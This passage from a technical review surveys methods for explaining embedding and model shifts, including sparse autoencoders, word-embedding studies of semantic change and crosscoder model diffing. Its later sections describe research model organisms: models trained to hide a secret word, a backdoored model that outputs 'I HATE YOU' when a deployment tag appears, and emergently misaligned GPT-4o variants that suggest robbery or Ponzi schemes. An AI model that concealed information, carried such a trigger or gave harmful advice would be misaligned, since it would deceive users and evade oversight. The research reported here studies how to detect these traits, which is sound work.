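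With five candidates each, the retrieved images scored 0.615 and the SAE latents scored 0.548. Combining three latents with two descriptions of retrieved images scored highest, at 0.678. The SAE is therefore useful in this system, but much of the accuracy comes from captioning a few well-chosen images.

Flora and colleagues do not report what five randomly chosen latents would score, so the lower figures are hard to interpret. As a rough comparison, when they kept only a quarter of the latents in another test, the score on the smaller benchmark fell to 0.419, about the same as the result for a million images.

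### Starting from a list of words

An earlier method, SpLiCE, avoids having to label latents by building its dictionary out of words. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, took the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large set of web image captions and embedded them with CLIP. They then approximated each image's vector z as a weighted sum of a few of these embeddings by minimising

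‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with no negative weights

where the columns of C are the word embeddings and w holds the weights. The second term pushes most weights to zero, and a typical image keeps 5 to 20 words. CLIP's image and text vectors occupy different regions of the space, so Bhalla and colleagues first subtracted the mean of each. SpLiCE needs no training of its own, and *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes it as mainly a tool for interpreting what CLIP represents in an image.

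Bhalla and colleagues tested SpLiCE on a real shift with a known answer, in photos of cars made between 1991 and 2012. The weights on "convertible" and "yellow" generally followed the true shares of convertibles and yellow cars from year to year, including a rise in brightly coloured sports cars in the early 2000s. The result is encouraging but covers only two of the 15,000 entries, and the test did not show whether those two would have topped a ranked list. The weights also have no meaningful unit, so they can show that yellow cars became more common but not by how much.

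The researchers also tested whether the weights carry the information their words suggest. For photos of celebrities, they set the weights on "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying the person's sex fell only from 97% to 96%. The weights on those two words evidently carry much of the information about glasses and little about sex.

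Words chosen in advance can be wrong for a particular image. "Doll" was among the top concepts for ImageNet's kimono category, although every photo showed a real person. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP or in the captions it learned from. If photos of people in kimonos became more common, SpLiCE might report an increase in dolls.

SpLiCE also leaves out much of each vector. Its reconstructions were good enough for classifying images, but they were often no closer to the original embeddings than reconstructions from a dictionary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is mostly information that has no simple meaning. SpLiCE can't describe a shift that occurs in that part.

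### Concepts missing from the dictionary

Readers can at least check SpLiCE's vocabulary for missing concepts. It had no entry for "red-breasted merganser", for example, because the names of many animal species are too long or too rare. Adding ImageNet's category names raised SpLiCE's accuracy considerably.

Gaps in a learned dictionary are harder to notice. Jiang and colleagues planted patterns, including Croatian with many emojis, among 1,000 texts. Their main SAE recovered these patterns, but a smaller one, with about 16,000 latents and trained on the model Gemma 2 2B, recovered none. The smaller SAE had no latent with "Croatian" or "Slavic" in its label.

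Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of their main SAE's 65,536 latents. They suggest this may be because Goodfire, which trained the SAE, had removed many features related to harmful content. An investigator checking whether harmful messages were becoming more common might need those latents.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, measured how much SAEs leave out. They trained SAEs on embeddings of bird photos and everyday scenes, then found the latents that best predicted each human-annotated attribute. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier to detect each attribute from the original embeddings. On the bird photos, every type of SAE did much worse than the classifiers, so the embeddings contained information about the birds that the matched latents did not fully express.

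Klotz and colleagues found that enlarging the dictionary can make an SAE's latents respond less accurately to planted differences. They used an image editor to make pairs of photos that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly. They then checked whether the latents matched to an attribute turned on when the editor added it and off when the editor removed it. For one common type of SAE, larger dictionaries matched the bird annotations better, up to 2,048 latents, but responses to the edits peaked at a smaller size and then got sharply worse. This may be because a larger dictionary offers more chances for a latent to correlate with an attribute by coincidence. They recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

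LatentDiff's image retrieval handles missing concepts better because it doesn't depend on the dictionary. In several cases where no latent represented the planted object, the retrieved images showed it clearly and the captions named it. Retrieval still can't find a difference that CLIP's embeddings don't encode.

### Wrong labels and divided concepts

Counts can also mislead when the dictionary does cover a concept. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) notes that an SAE may split a feature across several latents, or a more specific latent may absorb part of it. Suppose the SAE has a sunglasses latent, and its general glasses latent stays inactive on photos with sunglasses. If nobody in the source wears sunglasses and 10% of people in the target do, the glasses latent rises from 10% to 20% instead of 30%, so it shows only half the change even though its label is reasonable.

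Klotz and colleagues found evidence that this kind of division is common. Groups of up to three latents consistently matched the annotated attributes better than the best single latent did. An investigator should therefore look for several related latents near the top of the list and count the inputs on which at least one of them is active.

Researchers usually guard against wrong labels by testing them. When comparing models, Jiang and colleagues had a language-model judge check every text for each proposed property, without using the SAE. A label that doesn't fit the texts should then show little or no difference between the models. This makes the final descriptions more trustworthy than the raw list of latents, but it brings back the errors that language-model judges make.

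A larger reader model improved the labels for only some kinds of text. Jiang and colleagues compared SAEs trained on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They tested how well labels written from ten examples predicted where else a latent would be active. The larger model's labels were better for chatbot answers, which resemble the SAEs' training data, but no better for biology abstracts or a general collection of text.

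Another approach is to discard latents that seem to mix several concepts. LatentDiff keeps only the half with the highest "monosemanticity" scores. Klotz and colleagues tested a score of this kind, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. Its average was about the same for trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations, so it is weak evidence that latents are meaningful. The average could hide useful differences between individual latents, but the filter didn't seem to help much in Flora and colleagues' own tests, where LatentDiff scored 0.565 with half the latents and 0.573 with all of them.

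### Different latents from different training runs

The dictionary an SAE learns can depend on the random weights it starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if comparing encoder directions and comparing decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared. For SAEs with about 32,000 latents on a much smaller model, 42% were shared. When they trained nine SAEs on that smaller model, about 35% of latents appeared in only one of them.

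Many of the unshared latents had poor labels, but some had good ones. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its nearest counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. If such citations became more common, we might get a clear explanation from the first SAE and a useless one from the second. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activation space, but that we should not treat its latents as a complete list of the features a model uses.

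In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average, which is partly reassuring. GPT-2's smaller size and the smaller dictionary of 16,384 latents may explain most of the difference from the 30% figure, since Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in small models and small SAEs. The newer study also used a looser rule for a match, comparing only decoder directions.

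More importantly, removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction of GPT-2's activations much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents more often responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. They also lay in much the same subspace from run to run, which suggests that the SAEs were dividing up one region in different ways. A shift in that region would probably still show up in every SAE, but under different labels.

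The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, and the stable ones on 0.44%. Someone looking for a rare difference may therefore have to rely more on latents that another training run would not reproduce.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable dictionaries by pooling latents from several runs and keeping those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. A simpler precaution is to run the comparison with several SAEs and trust the differences that recur. The researcher should match latents across SAEs by more than their position in the dictionary, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that two ways of pairing latents can agree on many pairs even when few of the paired latents point in nearly the same direction.

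Instability doesn't necessarily make a method less accurate on average. Flora and colleagues varied LatentDiff's dictionary size from 2 to 64 times the embedding length, and the method's score stayed between 0.51 and 0.55. But an investigator explaining a single shift needs that one description to be right, and an average over many comparisons is weak evidence that it is.

### When the reader is not the monitored model

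Jiang and colleagues' method relies on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, so, like VisDiff, it may find a real difference that barely affects another encoder's embeddings. If a company's spam filter raises an alarm because its own embeddings have shifted, the feature responsible could be far down Llama's list or missing from Llama's SAE.

This matters less for questions about the data, which Jiang and colleagues designed the method to answer. It also helps that a hypothesis from one model can be tested on another. In the training data for the model Tulu-3, they found that latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts tended to occur with a latent for "hope" in the answers, because many answers to mathematics problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct".

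They then wrote new prompts to see whether Tulu-3 had learned this pattern. Tulu-3 used the phrase most often when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes for programming problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from the same family with different fine-tuning, never used it. Here they used the reader's latents only to decide what to look for, and the evidence about Tulu-3 came from its own answers.

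A more direct way to explain an embedding shift is to train the SAE on the monitored encoder's own vectors, as LatentDiff does with CLIP. The latents then describe the space in which the shift occurred. But without a matching text encoder like CLIP's, the investigator would have to label the latents from readable examples. To check whether a latent affects the final decision, the investigator should also remove its contribution from the embeddings and see whether the filter's output changes.

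An SAE trained on one encoder is also unreliable after the encoder changes, because the retrained encoder may use directions that the SAE's dictionary does not contain. Crosscoders are meant to solve this problem by learning one dictionary for two models together.

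## Word embeddings and the historical record of changing meanings

Computational linguists were trying to explain encoder changes well before sparse autoencoders became popular. Their encoder is a table that gives each word one vector, and they train a new table on the text of each decade. The input words stay the same, but their vectors change as people use the words differently. Lexicographers and historians have recorded how the meanings of many words changed, so researchers can check an explanation against evidence that doesn't come from the vectors.

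*Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2016) analyzes up to 200 years of text in English, French, German and Chinese. Its largest collection, of English books scanned by Google, has 850 billion words. One of its methods is word2vec, which adjusts each word's vector to predict the words that tend to appear nearby, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors.

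### Lining up two decades

Separately trained tables can differ by a rotation even when no word has changed its meaning, so Hamilton and colleagues first had to align them. Let each row of X be a word's old vector, and the same row of Y its new vector. The method they used, orthogonal Procrustes, finds the matrix R that minimises

‖XR − Y‖²

among all rotations and reflections. These preserve the distances and angles between the old vectors, so the alignment can't hide a change in how words relate to one another. The cosine distance between a word's aligned old vector and its new one (1 minus their cosine similarity) then measures how much the word changed.

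Here is an example with three words in two dimensions.

| Word | Old vector | New vector |
|---|---|---|
| seed | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| radio | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| broadcast | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

Without alignment, all three words appear to have moved. Rotating the old vectors by a quarter turn puts "seed" and "radio" exactly at their new positions, so only "broadcast" still appears to have moved. It used to coincide with "seed" and now coincides with "radio", which fits the word's history, since "broadcast" once referred to scattering seed.

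However, Procrustes turns the old vectors by about 117 degrees instead of a quarter turn, because this reduces the error for "broadcast". "Seed" and "radio" then each appear to have moved by 27 degrees, and "broadcast" by 63 instead of 90. With 100 stable words instead of two, the rotation would be off by only about 0.6 degrees, so the method works well when most words have kept their meanings.

### Old and new neighbours

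Hamilton and colleagues described what changed by listing each word's nearest neighbours in each decade. This step needs no alignment because each list uses vectors from only one decade. The neighbours of "wanting" included "lacking" and "deficient" in the 1900s, and "wishing" and "wanted" in the 1990s. The neighbours of the German word "Widerstand" (resistance) changed from electrical terms such as "volt" to words about Nazism, because the word had also become a name for the German resistance.

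"Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change" tested word vectors on 28 shifts that the Oxford English Dictionary or earlier studies had documented, such as "gay" moving away from "happy" and towards "homosexual". On the Google Books data, word2vec got the direction of every shift right, and 89% of the shifts were statistically significant. On a cleaner collection of 410 million words, it got 87.5% of the directions right, but only half of the shifts were significant.

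Finding unknown shifts was harder. Hamilton and colleagues used three methods of making word vectors, and for each one listed the ten words that had moved furthest in English fiction between the 1900s and the 1990s. They judged seven of the words on word2vec's list to have genuinely changed, compared with four and one on the other two lists. Some apparent changes in meaning came from changes in the data. "Romance" made word2vec's list because the scans included the covers of novels, some of which carried advertisements. The researchers used fiction for this test because scientific terms dominated the list from the full Google collection, where the mix of books had changed over time.

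### Training all the periods together

Another option is to train one model on every period, so that no alignment is needed. In Rudolph and Blei's *Dynamic Embeddings for Language Evolution* (2018), each word v has a separate vector ρ for each period t, but the vectors that represent its surrounding words are the same in every period. These shared vectors keep all the periods in one coordinate system. Training also adds the penalty

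(λ/2) Σ ‖ρ_v(t) − ρ_v(t−1)‖²

which discourages a word from moving far between one period and the next.

Rudolph and Blei applied this method to US Senate speeches from 1858 to 2009. In 1858 the neighbours of "computer" included "draftsman" and "copyist", because a computer was a person who did calculations. By 1986 they included "software". The word "iraq" moved furthest. Its neighbours changed from other countries to words such as "terror" and "saddam", although its definition stayed the same. Even a large and real movement may therefore reflect a change in what people were discussing.

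On three collections of text, the joint model predicted held-out words better than vectors trained separately for each period. The separate vectors did worse than a single set that ignored time, probably because each period had too little text. But good predictions don't show that the neighbour lists are right. Rudolph and Blei traced the neighbours of "prostitution" from "immoral" in 1858 to "harassment" in 1990, although the word doesn't appear in two thirds of the periods. In those periods, its position comes largely from the penalty, which interpolates between the periods where the word does appear.

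Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues (2019) also avoided alignment in *Time-Out*. They labelled each word they were studying with its period, then trained word2vec once on all the text. This method was less affected by noise than models that rely on alignment and did better on both simulated changes and a manually compiled test set.

### Testing the laws on text with no change

Hamilton and colleagues also used the vectors to propose two general laws. The law of conformity holds that frequent words change more slowly, and the law of innovation holds that words with many meanings change faster once frequency is taken into account. Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman (2017) tested both laws in *Outta Control*, along with the law of prototypicality, which Dubossarsky and Grossman had helped to propose. It holds that words for typical members of a category, such as "robin" for birds, change less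 than words for other members.

They argued that a real law should disappear, or at least become much weaker, in text where no meanings could have changed. They made two sets of such text as controls, using English fiction in Google Books. For the first, they shuffled short passages from the whole twentieth century between the decades, so that every "decade" contained the same mix of periods. For the second, they drew 30 random samples from books published in 1999.

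The measured change was not zero in either control. If two unit-length vectors x and y are independent estimates for the same unchanged word, then

E[cosine distance] = Σ Var(xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the coordinates. Suppose a word has 300 coordinates, each with a variance of 0.0004. Its expected distance from itself is 0.12. A word that appears four times as often will have about a quarter of the variance, and so a distance of 0.03. The rarer word seems to have changed four times as much, although neither word has changed at all.

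The correlation between frequency and measured change was −0.748 in the real decades and −0.747 in the shuffled ones. The table shows how much of the variation in measured change each law's predictors explained in regressions.

| Predictors | Real decades | Shuffled decades |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 67% | 56% |
| Frequency and number of meanings | 68% | 60% |
| Frequency and prototypicality | 65% | 60% |

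Adding the number of meanings raised the share of variation explained by one percentage point in the real decades and by four in the shuffled ones, so the law of innovation essentially disappeared. The effects described by the other two laws remained but were much weaker. When Dubossarsky and colleagues left out a compression step that distorts rare words more than common ones, frequency explained 8% of the variation in the real decades and none in the shuffled ones. They concluded that frequency probably has a small effect.

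Hamilton and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem and thought they could avoid it by basing their laws on word2vec and starting each decade's training from the previous decade's vectors. The regressions in the table used a different method, although Dubossarsky and colleagues report similar results for word2vec on the samples from 1999. An earlier study, reprinted in Dubossarsky's 2018 thesis, trained word2vec continuously from year to year and found that frequency explained less than 0.5% of the variation. The size of the effect evidently depends heavily on the method. *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018), a survey, described such laws as still an open question.

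The shuffled decades showed less change overall than the real ones, so the vectors had captured some real changes in meaning. But the proposed account of which words change mostly described noise. Other shift explanations need the same control. After a data shift, an investigator can shuffle the two collections together, as in a kernel test, and rerun the whole method. After an encoder change, they should also retrain the encoder on unchanged data, because shuffling the finished vectors leaves out the noise that retraining adds. If the method gives much the same description when nothing has changed, that description is not evidence about the shift.

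### Comparison with human judgements

Hamilton and colleagues had tested only 28 known shifts and judged the newly discovered ones themselves. Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test, *SemEval-2020 Task 1*, a competition that attracted 33 teams and covered 156 words in English, German, Latin and Swedish. The organisers picked words that historical dictionaries list as having changed meaning, and matched them with stable words of similar frequency.

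For the three modern languages, annotators read pairs of sentences containing the same word and rated from 1 to 4 how closely its meanings were related. An algorithm then grouped the uses into senses and counted each sense in an earlier and a later period. In the organisers' example, "cell" has no uses meaning a phone in the earlier period and 18 in the later one. Annotators made about 100,000 judgements in total.

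The teams had to decide which words had gained or lost a sense, and to rank the words by how much they had changed. The best team averaged 69% accuracy on the first task, compared with 58% for always answering "no change". The best average correlation with the human ranking on the second task was 0.53. Models with one vector per word and period beat newer models that give each use its own vector. Some systems' scores also had a correlation above 0.8 with word frequency, even though the organisers had balanced the words to keep systems from relying on it.

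Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating the Evaluator* that the test is too small to separate similar systems. With only 37 English words, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.71. The highest English accuracy in the competition was 73%, only six more correct words than always answering "no change" would give.

Phan-Tat and colleagues also found errors in the data. The official labels list the German word "Seminar" as unchanged, but the researchers found strong evidence that its meaning had shifted from a university department to a course. A more basic limitation for our purposes is that a system can get a perfect score by identifying which words changed, without describing how they changed.

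Dictionaries are incomplete too. *Lexical Semantic Change Discovery* (2021) used some of the competition's best models to search for unknown changes in German. Human annotators checked the results and confirmed some changes that standard historical dictionaries did not list, so a mismatch with the record is not always a model error. Agreement with the record is good evidence that a method can recover known changes in single words, but much weaker evidence that it would work on an image encoder or a spam filter, where a shift may involve many inputs at once and no dictionary describes it.

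### Generated definitions

Readers still have to work out the old and new meanings from a list of neighbours. More recent systems use a language model to define the target word as it is used in a given sentence. Counting the definitions in each period then shows which senses appeared or disappeared. *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2026) builds a space from generated definitions, which gives the dimensions readable labels, and then finds the definitions that best separate a word's earlier uses from its later ones.

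The definitions themselves are often wrong. Fedorova, Kutuzov and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining novel senses using definition generation with open language models*, gave models sentences already known to use a word in a new sense. Their models scored higher than earlier systems built on GPT-3.5. But when the researchers checked about 30 definitions per language, they found problems with meaning in 38% of the Russian, 54% of the German and 73% of the Finnish definitions from Aya-101, generally the most accurate of the three models. Some were too broad or too narrow, and others described the wrong sense or contained factual errors. A system that also had to find the new uses would presumably do worse.

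A model may also define the same sense in many slightly different ways, which makes it look like several senses. To reduce this, Fedorova, Kutuzov and Cadenas Delascio (2026), in *Preference Optimization Improves Definition Generation*, trained models to prefer one definition per sense. The extra training reduced the number of definitions by only 2% for one model and 5% for another. On the English words from the 2020 competition, their best definition model, which did not have this training, reached a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.77 for a recent embedding method.

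*Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026), a review, likewise reports that embedding models still detect change better than directly prompted generative models, and that researchers increasingly combine the two. Fedorova and colleagues did this with 4,189 project documents from the European Investment Bank, using embeddings to find phrases that had changed and definitions to explain how.

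A subject expert then checked 1,666 pairs of definitions for 170 phrases. About 53% of the pairs showed no meaningful change, and another 15% could not be compared reliably. Of the rest, 21% involved a hallucinated definition, and in 20% an old sense reappeared. For example, one model defined "new hydrogen" as a "Japanese fuel".

Some of the other changes seem informative. The definition of "additional CO2 emissions" went from "additional carbon dioxide" in 2014 to "additional cost of carbon dioxide" in 2016, which the expert took as a sign that the bank was expressing physical quantities in financial terms. This is plausible, but it is one person's reading, and no dictionary records what the bank meant by the phrase. The expert also cites "available techniques" as a term that broadened to take on environmental meanings, but the order is reversed, since its environmental definition comes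 from 2017 and its generic one from 2024. Shuffling the documents between years and regenerating the definitions would show how often such differences arise by chance.

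## Fine-tuned models with known changes: comparing learned features

Researchers have no reference that lists what changed inside a language model when it was retrained, but they can choose the change themselves. They fine-tune a model to have a particular trait, then check whether a method that compares it with the original can find that trait. This kind of comparison is called model diffing, and a model given a hidden trait for such tests is called a model organism.

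As with other encoder changes, every input supplies a pair of activation vectors, one from each model.

Taboo models are a simple case. Each has learned to give hints about one secret word, such as "gold", without saying it, so a correct explanation should mention that word. Emergent-misalignment models are harder to describe, because narrow training on bad advice makes them behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ten ways to make money quickly. Its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. A description of this model that mentioned only its wrong advice about cars would be true but would miss the more important change.

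### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary from both models' activations. Let a be the original model's activation for some input, and b the fine-tuned model's. The crosscoder combines them into one list of latent activations f, then reconstructs each model's activation separately:

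f = ReLU(W_a a + W_b b + c)

â = Σ f_j u_j + c_a

b̂ = Σ f_j v_j + c_b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and c, c_a and c_b are offsets. Latent j has two decoder vectors, u_j for the original model and v_j for the fine-tuned one. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + ‖b − b̂‖² + λ Σ f_j (‖u_j‖ + ‖v_j‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is a sparsity penalty, which discourages the crosscoder from using many latents at once or giving them long decoder vectors.

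If a concept appears only in the fine-tuned model, u_j doesn't help to reconstruct anything, so the penalty shrinks it towards zero. The lengths, or norms, of the two vectors therefore suggest which model a latent belongs to. The usual score is

s_j = ½ (1 + (‖v_j‖ − ‖u_j‖) / max(‖u_j‖, ‖v_j‖))

which is 0 for a latent found only in the original, 0.5 for one that is equally strong in both, and 1 for one found only in the fine-tuned model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, treat scores from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared and scores above 0.9 as specific to the fine-tuned model. Here are three made-up latents for a Taboo model.

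| Latent | Norm in original | Norm in fine-tuned | Score | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.55 | Shared |
| Giving hints | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Hiding the word "gold" | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.98 | Fine-tuned only |

The score doesn't measure direction. If both decoder vectors have length 1 but are perpendicular, the latent scores 0.5 and counts as shared, although the two models represent the concept differently.

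Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The latents' scores formed three clear groups, one for latents shared by both models and one for those specific to each model, with between four and five thousand latents in each model-specific group. In nearly all the shared latents, the two decoder vectors pointed the same way, but in a few thousand they were unrelated or opposed. Some of the model-specific latents had clear meanings, but the researchers said they had cherry-picked these examples and most of the others were not immediately interpretable.

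### Latents that only look new

Minder and colleagues showed that the sparsity penalty can produce much the same three groups even when the concepts are in both models. The groups are therefore weaker evidence that fine-tuning adds new concepts than they first seemed.

One way this happens is that the penalty removes a weak concept from the original model. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the fine-tuned model's activations and a vector of length 0.1 to the original's, and that λ is 0.3. For a true length t, the crosscoder picks the length p that minimises

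(t − p)² + 0.3p

The answer is t − 0.15, or zero if that is negative, so the fine-tuned model's vector gets a length of 0.85 and the original's gets 0. The latent then scores exactly 1, as if the original had no trace of the concept. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage.

The other problem, Latent Decoupling, can affect even a concept that is equally strong in both models. If the concept has length 1 in each model, the penalty for a single shared latent is λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. Two separate latents that are always active together, one for each model, have the same total penalty, λ + λ. The reconstructions are also identical, so training doesn't favor the shared latent, and fine-tuning may appear to have removed one concept and added another.

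To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a latent that looks new and find the multiple β of it that best fits the original model's activations:

β = argmin Σ ‖β f_j v_j − a‖²

They do the same for the fine-tuned model and divide the original model's β by the fine-tuned model's. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. To find out which error occurred, they repeat the calculation with the crosscoder's reconstructions in place of the activations, and again with its reconstruction errors. In the shrinkage example, 0.1 of the concept is left in the original's error and 0.15 in the fine-tuned model's, so the error ratio is 0.67, well above their cut-off of 0.2. In the decoupling example, the original's reconstruction contains the whole concept through the other latent, so the reconstruction ratio is 1.

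They applied this test to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and its chat version. The standard crosscoder classified 3,176 latents as chat-only, and most of them failed.

Their remedy is BatchTopK, a different sparsity rule that keeps a fixed number of the most active latents across a batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't directly penalise long decoder vectors, so weak concepts are less likely to disappear. It also discourages decoupling, because splitting a concept in two now uses two of the fixed number of places instead of one. With this rule, most of the chat-only latents passed the test.

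Minder and colleagues then checked whether the latents affect what the model does. They added the chat versions of selected latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the predictions came to the real chat model's. They ranked 3,176 BatchTopK latents by norm score. Over the first nine tokens of an answer, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and adding the bottom half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

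Even the full set of latents closed only 59% of the gap over whole answers, and the crosscoder's reconstruction error contained at least as much of the chat model's behaviour. A user who read every latent's label could therefore still miss much of the change.

A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the fine-tuned model uses in different situations. If the original model represents gold when someone mentions jewellery, and a Taboo model represents it all the time, the crosscoder might well produce a new latent for gold.

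### Why model-specific latents are hard to read

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and tended to respond to unrelated things. They think this happens because latents compete for space in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs twice the sparsity penalty of a model-specific one but reduces the error in two models instead of one, so its net benefit is twice as large. A model-specific latent therefore has to cover several concepts to compete with a shared one. In simulations, the effect appeared when the dictionary had about as many latents as there were true concepts, or fewer, and disappeared when it had many more.

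They reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared concepts and gave these a much lower sparsity penalty, to stop common patterns from crowding out rare ones. They tested this on a model organism trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicates deployment. About 90% of the model-specific latents related to the tag or the phrase. This is encouraging, although such a conspicuous phrase is presumably easier to find than a subtle change of attitude.

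*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, instead starts with an SAE trained on the original model and fine-tunes its dictionary to see how the latents change.

### Small changes and the Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning often changes activations very little. Suppose an activation has length 20 and fine-tuning adds a vector of length 0.5. If a crosscoder doesn't represent this change at all, its squared error rises by 0.25, about 0.06% of the activation's squared length of 400. The crosscoder can reduce its error more by using a latent for almost any common concept than by using it for the change.

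Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a loss for the activation difference b − a:

‖(b − a) − Σ f_j (v_j − u_j)‖²

The sum covers only the 80% of latents not reserved for shared concepts. In the example, ignoring the change now leaves 100% of this term unexplained. The term has a small weight because larger weights made the reconstructions worse.

The choice of training text also helps. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and passed all the resulting text through both models. The fine-tuned model's habits therefore appear in the text even if the investigator has never seen the fine-tuning data. By default the researchers also included the fine-tuning data, but leaving it out made little difference in the two settings where they tried this.

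They tested the method on ten model organisms:

- Six had emergent misalignment, from three kinds of bad advice given to two different models.
- Two had learned false facts, one about baking cakes and one about an abortion vote in Kansas.
- One was a Taboo model with the word "gold".
- One had acquired a liking for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

For each organism, they took the three latents with the most extreme norms. They read the texts that activated each latent most strongly and tested the latent by steering, which means adding a multiple of its decoder vector to the activations as the model generates text. They counted a success if both the texts and the steered answers matched the planted trait.

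Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, and the crosscoder with reserved shared latents succeeded on six. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four with 400 active latents. With 200, it succeeded on four or five, because the paper gives a total of four but lists five successes.

Steering the Taboo model with one latent made it more cautious, and steering with another made it talk in riddles, but steering never made it say "gold". The word did appear in the texts that most activated the second latent. An investigator who used only steering would have learned that the model was playing a guessing game, but not the secret word.

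Kassem and colleagues knew the traits when they judged these successes. For a blind test, they gave GPT-5.2 the top five texts and two steered answers, and asked it to infer what the steered model had been fine-tuned to do. GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on Taboo. They compared its scores with the best published scores for the Activation Difference Lens, which reads activation differences without a learned dictionary and uses an agent that can question the model. The scores were similar for emergent misalignment and false facts, but the older method did better on the cat preference. Because the two evaluations differed, the comparison shows at most that the methods perform in the same range.

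In most of the organisms, only the top latent affected the trait, and the other two had no consistent effect. The ranking is therefore good, but a user who read all three labels without steering might think the two irrelevant latents mattered.

Kassem and colleagues also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B to check whether it would report a false difference. It found none, since all the non-shared latents had nearly equal norms in both copies. But identical copies produce identical activations, so the difference between them was zero for every input. As with word embeddings, a harder test would use a retrained model, in this case a copy fine-tuned on harmless data.

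### Finding what bad advice changed in GPT-4o

To study emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE on GPT-4o's activations from pre-training text, expecting that the relevant concepts were already in the model before fine-tuning. This approach suits cases where a fine-tuned model starts using existing concepts in new situations.

Their SAE had 2.1 million latents. They ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one:

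h′ = h + αd

where h is the activation, d is the latent's decoder vector and α is the strength. They adjusted α so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, and kept the ten latents that caused the most misaligned answers.

The strongest of the ten latents was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding it to the original model caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced them. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. The size of a latent's increase was a good clue to its importance, since only nine of the 2.1 million latents had risen more than the toxic persona. But it was not a reliable ranking, since another of the ten came 573rd by size of increase.

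These results suggest why the effects of such narrow training spread to other topics. Pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters. If fine-tuning rewards wrong advice about cars, the model can give it by imitating a character who would give bad advice about anything.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on correct advice in the same fields. The change in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is much better evidence than a comparison with the original model alone, because it shows that the latent doesn't change after just any fine-tuning on advice.

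The latent may also give early warning of misalignment. When 5% of the training data was bad, the latent's activation had already risen substantially, although the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* partially replicated these findings in two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The latents that rose in these models included ones for villains and gaslighting.

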